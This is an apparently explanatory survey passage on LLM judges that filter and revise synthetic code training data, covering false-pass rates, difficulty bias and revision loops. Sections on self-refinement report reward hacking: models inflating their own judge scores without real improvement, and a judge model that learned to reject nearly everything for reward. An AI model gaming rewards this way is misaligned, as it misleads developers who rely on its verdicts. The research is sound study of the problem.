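Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation and found a much cruder failure. The evaluation used 421 Python problems and three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from tests, and one trained the same way with rewards from a judge. The first run had 32 saved answers to each problem. For the second run, Fetanat downloaded the released models and generated 128 new answers to each problem on different hardware.

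The original model produced invalid Python in about 0.4% of its answers in both runs. For the judge-trained model, the share rose from 0.42% to 66.90%, and for the test-trained model from 0.42% to 63.04%. Nearly all the errors were surplus or mismatched closing brackets, as in this line:

```
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Python can't run a program that contains this line. Yet even with a correct reference solution in its prompt, the main judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 60.56% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers, compared with 83.35% of its valid ones. The prompt also required a one-character verdict with no reasoning, which may have made the judge less accurate. Of the answers it approved from this model, 59.49% were invalid, so a developer who filtered with these verdicts would have built a training set mostly of code that doesn't run.

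The damage hardly showed in the usual summary score, which Fetanat measured as the chance that a judge accepts at least one of several answers to a problem. With one answer per problem, the judge-trained model scored 16 points below the original. But with 128 answers, it scored 96.44% and the original scored 97.15%, because the judge accepted at least one answer to almost every problem. When Fetanat ran the same answers against tests, the judge-trained model scored 28.27% and the original scored 44.18%. Many prompts didn't give the function name that the tests required, which lowered these test scores, but the gap between the models remained.

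The cause of the damage is unknown. The model files may have been corrupted, or the software may have loaded them or formatted the prompts incorrectly, and the surviving records aren't enough to determine which. The results therefore don't show that training with a judge taught the model to exploit the judge, especially since the model trained with tests had the same fault. The study covers one incident and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen.

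The finding about the judge doesn't depend on the cause. In a separate experiment, Fetanat took a sample of 13,472 answers from the original model, the same size as the first run's, and added one surplus bracket to nearly all of them. The judge accepted 60.2% of the damaged answers, compared with 84.1% of the same answers before the change. It may have treated the bracket as a trivial slip in otherwise sound code. The judge's size didn't prevent this, as a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted only 30.4% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers.

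Fetanat's remedy is a syntax check with Python's parser, which the Llama 3 and Seed-Coder pipelines already include. Requiring answers to pass both the check and the judge lowered the 128-answer score of the judge-trained model from 96.44% to 66.51% and left the original model's score unchanged. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of syntactically valid answers next to every judge score and comparing that share between runs. The check takes very little compute, but it doesn't test whether valid code is correct.

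### Training a small judge on test results

Developers can also improve a judge by training it on code labelled correct or incorrect by tests. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) did this with four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Five small models wrote Java solutions to benchmark problems, and the researchers used tests to label each solution. They then fine-tuned the judges on 19,484 of these solutions and evaluated them on 5,641 solutions to other problems.

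All four judges improved after training. Agreement with the tests rose from 0.35 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, slightly above the 0.54 of GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model that had no such training. False passes fell from 48% to 8% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 78% to 15% for Gemma-3-4B. However, all the judges with published error rates rejected more correct code after training, which is a real drawback for a pipeline that already loses too many hard prompts.

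Training on the pass or fail labels from the tests helped the judges. Also training them to predict details, such as the error message or the expected output, brought no significant further benefit.

The trained judges' confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Crupi and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the judge gave to its one-token verdict. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, Llama-3.2-3B was right about more than 80% of the solutions it judged correct and about 90% of those it judged wrong. This threshold left 25% of the solutions without a verdict. A developer could send those to a stronger judge or write tests for them. Discarding them might again remove hard prompts, if the judge is least confident about those.

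These judges were trained and evaluated on the same benchmarks, using answers from the same five models. Their error rates could be considerably higher on answers from other models or on other kinds of tasks.

### Auditing a judge before relying on it

A judge's error rates depend on the code, the prompt and the model that wrote the answers, so a developer has to measure them on the pipeline's own output. The developer samples answers before any filtering, uses a more reliable method to determine which are correct, and runs the judge with the exact prompt and settings that the pipeline will use. This gives the false-pass rate $b$ (the share of wrong answers that the judge passes) and the false-rejection rate $r$ (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The developer also needs to count missing verdicts separately. Zhao and colleagues found that one general-purpose Qwen judge gave a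 verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, so a pipeline that treated the rest as rejections would discard more than half its data, whether or not the code was correct.

A single accuracy figure hides both rates. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q(1-r) + (1-q)(1-b),$$

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-q)\,b}{q(1-r) + (1-q)\,b}.$$

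Accuracy barely registers the damage that a judge's errors do on hard prompts. With the error rates that Crupi and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy drops only from 83% to 78% as the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 10%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 3% to 71%. The next table applies several measured pairs of error rates to hard prompts:

| Judge | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Accuracy when 10% of answers are correct | Accepted answers that are wrong |
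|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 50% | 28% | 52% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Java | 23% | 16% | 78% | 71% |
| Six current models, short programs | 1.0% | 3.7% | 99% | 9% |
| A judge that rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | None accepted |

Rejecting every answer scores higher on accuracy than GPT-4.1-mini but produces no training data. The third row shows how much more accurate judges would help if their error rates stayed low on hard prompts. That is doubtful, because wrong answers to hard problems are likely to contain subtler mistakes than the bugs in those short programs. An audit should report both error rates separately for easy and hard prompts. The answering model's success rate is a suitable measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on the judge.

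A test of a model judge needs both correct and incorrect programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) points out that in parts of UOJ-Bench, an existing benchmark, every program is faulty, so a judge could get a perfect score there by always answering "wrong". The paper introduces USACO-Judge, a set of accepted and rejected contest programs at different levels of difficulty, and confirms each label by rerunning the program on the official tests. When a judge has to choose among several answers to a problem, its choice makes no difference if they are all correct or all wrong. *JURIST* (2026), which trains a small judge to make such choices, therefore also reports accuracy on only the problems that have both correct and wrong answers.

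The correctness labels also need checking. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that the released tests for one set of programs defined their checks but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, along with 252 buggy ones. Running the tests on a few programs known to be wrong would reveal this kind of fault immediately. A person should then read the cases where the judge and the tests disagree, as well as some where they agree, because correcting only the disagreements tends to favour the judge.

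A judge that accepts none of 50 wrong answers could still have a true false-pass rate of about 6%. With 200 wrong answers, a measured rate of 5% is accurate to within about three percentage points. Correct answers are scarce on hard prompts. If the model generating the answers is right one time in ten, the developer needs about 2,000 answers to find 200 correct ones and measure false rejections equally well. Many answers to the same few problems give a less precise estimate than the same number spread over different problems, because a judge that misreads a task will probably misjudge several answers to it.

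## What does strict filtering do to hard problems and to the trained model?

Meta reported that strict judging removed hard prompts and lowered benchmark scores, but gave no figures. Gureja and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, measured both effects in controlled experiments. They filtered synthetic coding data in different ways, trained the same model on each dataset, and compared the scores.

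Each run started from Command 7B, a Cohere model that had only been pretrained. The training data combined 70,000 synthetic examples that had passed the filter, 70,000 public competitive-programming examples and a small share of non-code data. DeepSeek-V3 usually wrote both the synthetic solutions and their tests. The researchers trained each version with three random seeds and averaged pass@1 over six benchmarks that together cover Python, C++, Java and JavaScript.

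The number of synthetic examples stayed at 70,000, so a stricter filter could do harm only by changing which examples were in the dataset. In a pipeline with a limited supply of prompts, strict filtering would also shrink the dataset.

### More tests, fewer hard problems

Requiring each answer to pass two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points. Requiring three or four lowered it, while hard problems disappeared from the dataset. Another Cohere model, Command A, rated the problems' difficulty.

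A model that writes a test has to work out the right output, and it probably makes more mistakes on hard problems. Suppose each test wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers to hard problems and 2% of correct answers to easy ones. If the tests' faults are independent, one test removes 10% of the correct answers to hard problems, and four tests remove 34% ($1 - 0.9^4$). For easy problems, the loss rises only from 2% to 8%.

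The missing hard problems might still have been unrelated to the lower scores, so Gureja and colleagues varied difficulty directly. They built one dataset with 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems, and another with 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy. The model trained on the harder mix scored 6 points higher, twice the gain from the second test, even though only a fifth of the synthetic data had changed.

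To find enough hard problems for this experiment, the researchers accepted answers that passed just 60% of their tests, so the harder mix won even though some of its answers had failed tests. The experiment doesn't show whether stricter checking would have increased the gain. The difficulty ratings are also imperfect, because Command A saw the solution as well as the problem and may have rated some problems as hard because their solutions were long or elaborate.

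Better tests helped more reliably than additional tests of the same kind. The study compared three ways of prompting a model to write them:

- With minimal prompting, the model saw only the problem and wrote at least three tests.
- With structured prompting, it also saw a candidate solution and the existing tests, and aimed for eight tests that covered edge cases.
- With contrastive prompting, it saw several solutions and wrote tests that at least one of them would fail.

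When answers had to pass every test, structured prompting produced a model 3 points better than minimal prompting did, and contrastive prompting added another point. Since structured prompting aimed for eight tests, a large number of tests isn't harmful in itself. Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised pass@1 by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, lowered it by 1 in Python, and barely changed it in JavaScript.

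### Accepting answers that fail a few tests

Gureja and colleagues also varied the share of tests an answer had to pass, from 10% to 100%. In most of the four languages, thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results, and requiring answers to pass every test gave worse ones.

Whether a lower threshold helped depended on the tests. On LBPP, a benchmark designed to be harder than similar ones, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised the score by 1 point with structured tests but lowered it by half a point with minimal ones. Both changes are small for an experiment with three seeds, but the pattern makes sense. Suppose eight good tests check a function that should sort words by length, and one of them wrongly requires words of equal length to be in alphabetical order. A 70% threshold keeps the correct function, which passes seven of the eight, and rejects `sorted(words)`, which fails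 most of them. With only four shallow tests, `sorted(words)` might fail just one, and the 70% threshold would keep it.

In the study's human review, about half of the rejected answers passed junior programmers' tests, which suggests why requiring a perfect score wastes so much data. The problems weren't especially ambiguous, since the junior and senior programmers' tests agreed well, at 0.77 out of a possible 1. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' was far lower, at 0.07. It rose only to 0.09 when the researchers limited the comparison to samples whose model-written tests the reviewers had found correct, so incorrect tests were not the only problem.

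### Letting a judge choose the answers

Another experiment replaced the tests with a model judge, either GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge read several attempts at each problem and chose one it considered correct, without running any code. Training on either judge's choices worked about as well as training on answers that passed the structured tests, and better than training on answers that passed the minimal tests.

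The datasets were nevertheless quite different. The test-filtered set shared 32.6% of its data with Claude's set and 32.9% with GPT's, and the two judges' sets overlapped by 49%. Gureja and colleagues suggest that judges recognise good answers that tests miss. Alternatively, many different selections from the same pool may be about equally useful, in which case neither filter contributes much. The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen set of the same size, which would help separate these explanations.

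This result is also weak evidence about strict judges like Meta's, which evaluated only one answer to each prompt. The judges in this study could choose among several attempts, so a problem could stay in the dataset as long as one attempt looked right.

### When wrong answers made better training data

An experiment at NVIDIA seems to show that the correctness of training solutions hardly matters. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran et al., 2025) presents a dataset of 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the solutions, and each example includes the model's reasoning and final code.

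To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers took 445,618 solutions to problems from CodeContests, a collection that comes with tests. Only 151,251 of these solutions, or 34%, passed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all the solutions, on only the correct ones, and on an equal number of incorrect ones:

| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | CodeContests pass@1 |
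|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Correct solutions only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, the model trained entirely on wrong solutions beat the one trained entirely on correct solutions by 5.3 points. On CodeContests, the two scored almost the same.

The two sets were the same size, but they covered different problems. DeepSeek-R1 solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so its correct solutions come disproportionately from easy problems and its incorrect solutions from hard ones. Ahmad and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted the solutions by difficulty. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of correctness from the effect of difficulty.

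The unfiltered set also has the advantage of being almost three times as large as either of the others. Training on a random sample of 151,251 of its solutions would have shown how much of its 7.1-point lead over the correct set came from size, but the researchers didn't report doing this.

*OpenCodeReasoning* prioritizes a wide range of problems over correct solutions. Each response in the published dataset must contain reasoning and code that parses, but the code doesn't have to pass tests. NVIDIA's follow-up, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025), describes similar checks, which removed very few responses.

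### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

Gureja and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by taking one solution that passed the tests and one that failed for each problem. This gave them two datasets of about 41,000 examples with identical problems. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the model trained on failing ones.

The labels "correct" and "incorrect" are loose here. On average, solutions in the correct set passed 85% of their tests and those in the incorrect set passed 5%, so the experiment compares code that mostly works with code that hardly works. It also leaves out every problem for which the researchers couldn't obtain both kinds of solution, and these probably include many of the hardest.

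The NVIDIA and Cohere results are compatible. A filter that keeps only correct answers can make the model worse by removing the most useful problems, even if a correct answer is better training data than a wrong answer to the same problem. If correctness added about 3 points in NVIDIA's experiment too, the harder problems would have to add a little over 8 for the model trained on incorrect answers to score 5.3 points higher. That is plausible, given that Cohere gained 6 points by shifting a fifth of its synthetic data from easy to hard. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, though, so this is only a rough check.

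*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from wrong answers because they are often only partly wrong. For example, a solution to a contest problem might identify the right algorithm and explain it at length, but stop a loop one step too early. Nearly all of the tokens in that solution would still be sound training data.

A small coding experiment fits that explanation. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned three models on sets of 354 Python solutions. Wrong solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, gave better results than correct solutions written by people. The researchers suggest that the synthetic text also helped because it was closer to what the trained models would have written.

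Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model reaches a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. Models trained on correct solutions solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles, compared with 16% to 21% for models trained on wrong ones. Even training on wrong solutions helped, since the models could solve almost none of the puzzles beforehand.

### Comparing filters with a random sample

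Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, included the random sample that the other studies lacked. They generated 63,200 answers to coding questions with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that remained. For comparison, they also trained on 31,600 answers chosen at random and on the full 63,200. This table gives some of the results, averaged over three coding benchmarks:

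| How the answers were selected | Examples | Average code score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63,200 | 27.4 |
| fastText classifier | 31,600 | 27.2 |
| Majority consensus | 31,600 | 26.6 |
| GPT judge | 31,600 | 25.5 |
| Random choice | 31,600 | 25.1 |

The half selected by the judge beat the random half by only 0.4 points, within the margin of error. Keeping every answer, including the wrong ones, beat the random half by 2.3 points. In this setting, a developer who has already paid to generate the answers appears to be better off keeping them all than using the judge to discard half.

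Training on the half of the examples selected by fastText, a small text classifier, worked nearly as well as training on the full dataset, but the classifier didn't check correctness. Guha and colleagues had trained it to prefer answers written by DeepSeek-R1 to answers written by GPT-4o-mini, so it selected text that resembled DeepSeek-R1's. Since no filter clearly beat using the full dataset, they left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

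Filtering with model-written tests did worse than random selection. GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each answer that contained Python code, and the researchers trained on 16,000 examples from the filtered pool and, for comparison, on 16,000 random ones. The model trained on the filtered set scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5 for the random set, and it also did worse on the other two benchmarks. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The tests may have been poor, or they may have favoured easier problems, but the published results don't show which.

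The size of the trained model may matter as well. An earlier OpenThoughts dataset kept mathematics and code answers only if they passed a check. Training on this dataset instead of the unchecked version lowered the average code score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.2 to 21.8 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 43.8 to 45.8. One comparison at each size is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to large ones.

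*OpenThoughts* also gives reason to doubt that harder problems always improve coding. Training on the coding questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest gave an average code score of 27.7, slightly below the 28.6 from a random selection. The harder questions did raise the average across all subjects from 39.7 to 43.0, but the gain came from mathematics and science. The pool already consisted of competition problems and code golf, in which programmers try to write the shortest possible program, so selecting the hardest questions may have added little. Cohere's 6-point gain therefore shouldn't be treated as typical of training on harder data.

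Filtering helped in a more recent experiment. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write five solutions to each problem, with an instruction to make each one different from those before it. They then trained the same model on all five, as if it had written each one independently. Their method normally keeps wrong solutions, but they also tested a version that kept only those that passed the benchmark's own tests. They trained on half of each benchmark's problems and evaluated on the other half:

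| Benchmark | Solutions kept | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@100 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

Pass@100 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts, so it includes problems that the model solves only occasionally. If filtering had made the model unable to solve these, pass@100 should have fallen. The small changes on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which consist of short Python functions, could be due to chance. On DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, pass@100 rose even though the filter discarded 72% of the solutions.

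Fithian and colleagues didn't replace the discarded solutions, so the filtered version also had less training data, and they trained each version only once. Even so, the result conflicts with NVIDIA's. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1's failed attempt at a hard problem may contain ideas that are new to a weaker student, whereas a model training on its own failed attempts gets only what it could already write. Test quality may also matter, because the benchmarks' tests are probably more reliable than the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote for OpenThoughts.

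Developers haven't settled on one practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, still filters part of its code data for correctness. The pipeline generates up to 16 answers to each prompt with QwQ-32B and checks them against tests written by GPT-4.1.

### Keeping hard problems without revising their answers

A developer who wants to keep more hard problems can lower the threshold, and Cohere's results support this when the tests are good. If the judge scores correctness and style separately, as Meta's did, the developer could drop only the style requirement, which would recover working code without admitting answers the judge scored as incorrect. A developer could also lower the threshold only for hard prompts. Gureja and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the same threshold at every difficulty level.

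Setting a quota for each level of difficulty, as in Cohere's mix of 40% hard problems, controls the balance directly but can mean discarding a lot of data. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, the filter kept 608 easy answers and 82 hard ones. To bring the hard share back to 20%, the developer would have to cut the easy answers to 328, losing 41% of all accepted answers. The developer could instead train on the hard examples more often, as ByteDance did for Seed-Coder, but about a third of the accepted hard answers in the example are wrong, and training would repeat those too. Neither method recovers a problem that has no accepted answer.

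Sampling more answers to hard problems can recover some of the problems that filtering removes. *DART-Math* (2024), a study of synthetic data for mathematics, traced the bias towards easy problems to sampling the same number of answers for every problem. Ahmad and colleagues noticed the same imbalance in DeepSeek-R1's output and generated more solutions for about 4,500 hard problems.

This is still current practice, for example in Ficek and colleagues' competition-programming pipeline. SFT on the resulting data raised their smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of olympiad-level problems, from 17.6% to 70.7%. They didn't compare this with using an equal number of solutions per problem, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra sampling.

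Extra solutions may also be useful when a problem already has a correct one. Gureja and colleagues compared training on one, two and five solutions per problem, and average pass@1 was higher with two or five than with one. They attribute this to the variety of the solutions, although having more examples may have helped too.

The cost of sampling rises quickly with difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer is

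$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer, a developer needs 29 attempts when the model succeeds 10% of the time and 299 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The judge also has to be much more accurate on harder problems. At a 1% success rate, if a judge accepts every correct answer and only 5% of wrong ones, 83% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If the model never solves the problem, the developer has to find a stronger teacher, drop the problem or revise the answer.

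## Does revising an answer until the judge approves make it better?

If the judge rejects every sampled answer to a hard prompt, a developer can send one back for revision until it passes. This reliably produces more accepted answers, but many of the additional ones may be wrong.

### What repeated attempts do to the training set

The earlier example had 200 hard prompts, and the model had a 30% chance of solving each. Suppose instead that it solves half of them 60% of the time and never solves the other half. The average is still 30%, and the judge still passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The pipeline makes independent attempts at each prompt and stops at the first one the judge accepts:

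| Attempts allowed | Answers kept | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 54 | 28 | 66% |
| 2 | 122 | 75 | 47 | 61% |
| 3 | 143 | 82 | 61 | 57% |
| 5 | 166 | 86 | 80 | 52% |
| 10 | 189 | 87 | 102 | 46% |

The second attempt adds about 21 correct answers and 19 wrong ones. The sixth to tenth attempts together add less than one correct answer and 22 wrong ones. By the sixth attempt, almost every solvable prompt has an accepted answer, so the remaining attempts go to prompts the model can't solve. Each attempt on those prompts has a 20% chance of a false pass, and after ten attempts, 89 of the 100 unsolvable prompts have an accepted answer.

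In general, if the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the judge has false-pass rate $b$ and false-rejection rate $r$, the judge accepts a single attempt with probability

$$a = p(1-r) + (1-p)\,b,$$

and the prompt stays in the training set with probability $1-(1-a)^n$ after up to $n$ attempts. The chance that its accepted answer is correct is $p(1-r)/a$, however many attempts the pipeline allows. More attempts lower the quality of the whole set only because they let in more prompts for which $p$ is low.

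A more accurate judge limits the damage. After ten attempts, 56% of the accepted answers would be correct if the judge passed 10% of wrong answers, and 91% if it passed 1%. The damage is also smaller if the judge's mistakes are consistent. If it always passed wrong answers to the same 20 unsolvable prompts and never to the other 80, ten attempts would leave wrong answers to 20 of these 100 prompts, instead of the 89 expected if its mistakes were independent. Real judges probably fall between these extremes.

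### How a revision differs from a fresh attempt

A model revising an answer sees the failed attempt and the judge's objection, so its revision can be better or worse than an independent attempt. In the earlier sorting example, the judge's objection to `sorted(words)` led the model to the fix. A similar hint may help it solve a problem that it would never have solved by starting again.

But the judge might miss that bug and object only to the missing documentation. The model then adds a comment that the function returns the words in order of length. The code is still wrong, but the judge may now be more likely to pass it. A round of revision therefore changes both $p$ and $b$, and improves the training set only if the gain in correct answers outweighs the extra false passes.

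Pushing a judge's score higher after it has stopped tracking quality is called over-optimisation. In a simple model, the judge's score is the answer's true quality $Q$ plus an independent error $E$, both normally distributed. Among answers whose scores differ by one point, the expected difference in quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

If quality and the judge's error vary equally between versions, half of any gain in score reflects better code. Once the model has fixed every fault it can, later versions barely differ in quality, and almost all of any further gain comes from the judge's error. An edit that raises the score can also make the code worse, for example when the model replaces a working loop with a tidier one that stops a step early.

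A yes/no judge puts less of this pressure on an answer than a scoring judge does, because revision stops once the answer passes instead of continuing in search of a higher score.

### Stopping when the judge sees no further improvement

Llama 3's judge held every answer to a fixed standard, whereas *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), another Meta project, compares each revision with the version before it. A single model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, writes feedback on an answer, revises the answer, and compares the two versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it picks the new version, it repeats the process on that one. The loop ends when it picks the old version or after ten rounds. On about 78,000 prompts from a general-purpose dataset that included coding, most answers went through only one or two revisions.

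This loop never removes a prompt, so it keeps the hard prompts that strict filtering would remove. But it sets no minimum standard, so a program that doesn't work stays in the dataset if the model can't produce a version that it judges to be better.

The reported gains are large. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on the original answers and on the refined ones, and had other models compare the results. According to the paper's abstract, judges preferred the models trained on refined answers in over 74% of comparisons, but the rates in its detailed results range from 61.6% to 72.1%. The highest rates came from Llama 3.3-70B, the paper's example of a refiner and judge. GPT-4 also preferred the loop's final answer to the best of ten fresh answers 98.4% of the time.

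Nearly all of this evidence is one model's preference for another model's text. Cayir and colleagues report no results from running code, so the study doesn't show whether the refined programs work any better. In one task with answers that could be checked mechanically, forming an acronym from a title, the loop was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for answers written in one go. That gain is much smaller than a 98.4% preference rate suggests. The loop also halved the length of deliberately wordy answers, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

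The researchers then had the judge repeat its comparisons, with the two answers in random order. It always chose the first revision over the original, as it had before. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four revisions, and to about 50% for the last comparison, between the version the loop had kept and the one it had rejected, so the decision to stop was close to random. Later rounds brought little that the judge itself could reliably recognise as an improvement.

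### When the judge's scores part from people's

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, were the first to show clearly that a model refining its own text can raise its own scores without improving the text for human readers. They had the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, play both author and judge in editing college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. The researchers ran five rounds on each of 23 essays, under four settings that varied how much of the earlier exchange each role could see. Three people then graded every version with the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

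With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined. With GPT-4, the gap between judge and human scores was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as the judge. The inflation appeared when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw more. When one role saw more than the other, the gap between model and human scores was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the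 rubric in the same way.

Researchers later ran revised code and found that a judge's approval does not always match the test results for code either. The essay result alone left this uncertain, because the quality of an essay is partly a matter of taste.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures whether judges help other models produce better answers. In its revision task, a model writes an answer, a judge rates and criticises it, and the model can revise it up to nine times. The judge then ranks the versions, usually by comparing them in pairs, and chooses the best one. The original answer is always among the candidates, so a good judge should never make the result worse.

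One of the worst results came from pairing SFR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge, with Qwen2.5-72B on the 378 Python problems of MBPP+. The original answers solved 76.2% of the problems (288), while the versions the judge finally chose solved 70.4% (266). The judge must therefore have rejected at least 22 working programs in favour of revisions that failed the tests.

In the same experiment, the revisions included a working solution to 9 of the 90 problems that the original answers failed, while nine fresh samples per problem included one for 32. Starting again worked much better here than revising in response to the judge's criticism, although revision often ended after a few rounds and so had fewer chances.

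### Whether written criticism helps to repair code

Revision sometimes helped in JETTS. With feedback from the largest SFR-Judge, which has 70 billion parameters, revision raised Llama 3.1-8B's score on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, from 31.7% to 34.8%. But the score reached 36.1% when the same judge chose among ten independent answers instead. Across mathematics, code and instruction following, revision with any of the six judges that wrote critiques produced no average gain over both a direct answer and a choice among ten.

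Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions to find out why. In some, the judge praised a wrong answer for being clear, so the model left the error in place. In others, the judge criticised minor points of style in a correct answer, and the model sometimes introduced an error while revising it. The judges dated from 2024 and early 2025, and many were much smaller than the models they criticised, so current judges should do better. The second fault is especially dangerous in a pipeline that revises rejected answers, because some of those answers were already correct.

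A critic can learn to give more useful feedback if its training rewards the revisions that result. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, generated four critiques of each answer and had the model that wrote the answer produce five revisions from each critique. A judge then compared every revision with the original. The reward for a critique $c$ was

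$$U(c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers revision $j$ to the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge made each comparison in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

They tested the method on answers from Llama models, running the code before and after revision. With Llama 3-8B as the critic, the pass rates were:

| Source of the revised answers | MBPP | MBPP+ |
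|---|---|---|
| Original answers, no revision | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Revision without a critique | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Critic without special training | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Critic trained to write critiques that a judge prefers | 39.0% | 39.6% |
| Critic trained on the revisions that result | 41.1% | 40.3% |

Written criticism helped fix some of the code, even though the critic hadn't run it. Training the critic with this method added about two to three points. A 70-billion-parameter critic without this training did about as well as the small trained one. But the original answers were weak for such simple problems, and probably contained many obvious bugs.

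On a separate set of coding prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained critic's revisions to the originals about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. The pass rates rose by only five to seven points. The different prompts and improvements that tests don't measure could explain some of the difference, but it suggests that GPT-4 preferred many revisions that didn't turn a failing program into a working one.

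People's ratings of a critique didn't reliably predict whether it would improve the answer. Human reviewers rated critiques from a critic trained on a judge's preferences above those from the other two comparison models, but the resulting revisions were no better. Yu and colleagues found that these critiques tended to analyse an answer at length but were vague about what to change.

More recent judges produced larger gains outside coding. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a single round of revision on medical and scientific questions. Average scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points across all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B led to larger gains than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison.

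Another model graded the answers against a rubric, and the judge had seen that rubric when it chose which faults to address. It wrote the feedback in a separate step without the rubric, but its choice of faults still reflected what the grader would look for. In a coding pipeline, this would be like taking advice from someone who has read the hidden tests. The answers may well have improved, since a rubric lists things a good answer should contain, but the gains are probably larger than a judge could achieve without seeing the rubric.

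Zhang and colleagues also found that the judging method with the most accurate verdicts wasn't always the most useful for training. So a developer can't tell whether a judge's feedback will help just by measuring its false passes and false rejections. The developer also has to use the feedback to revise some answers and then run the revised code.

### Judges that test the code before criticising it

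A judge that can run code has better grounds for its criticism. *Beyond the Verdict* presents Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter judge that writes and runs its own tests. It receives the problem and the program, but not the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and a written diagnosis. If it suspects a bug that some input would expose, it also returns a short program that generates such an input.

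One contest program passed every official test despite a bug. It used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, but the problem allowed 0 as an actual minimum. Arbiter identified the conflict and ran the program on a one-element list with a minimum of 0, and the program wrongly reported that no solution existed. Feedback like this gives a reviser the faulty line and a case to check.

Arbiter's developers initially rewarded it in training only for correct verdicts. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped running tests. In the final version, most of the reward for rejecting a faulty program depends on finding an input that breaks it, and a correct rejection without such an input earns 0.05 out of 1.

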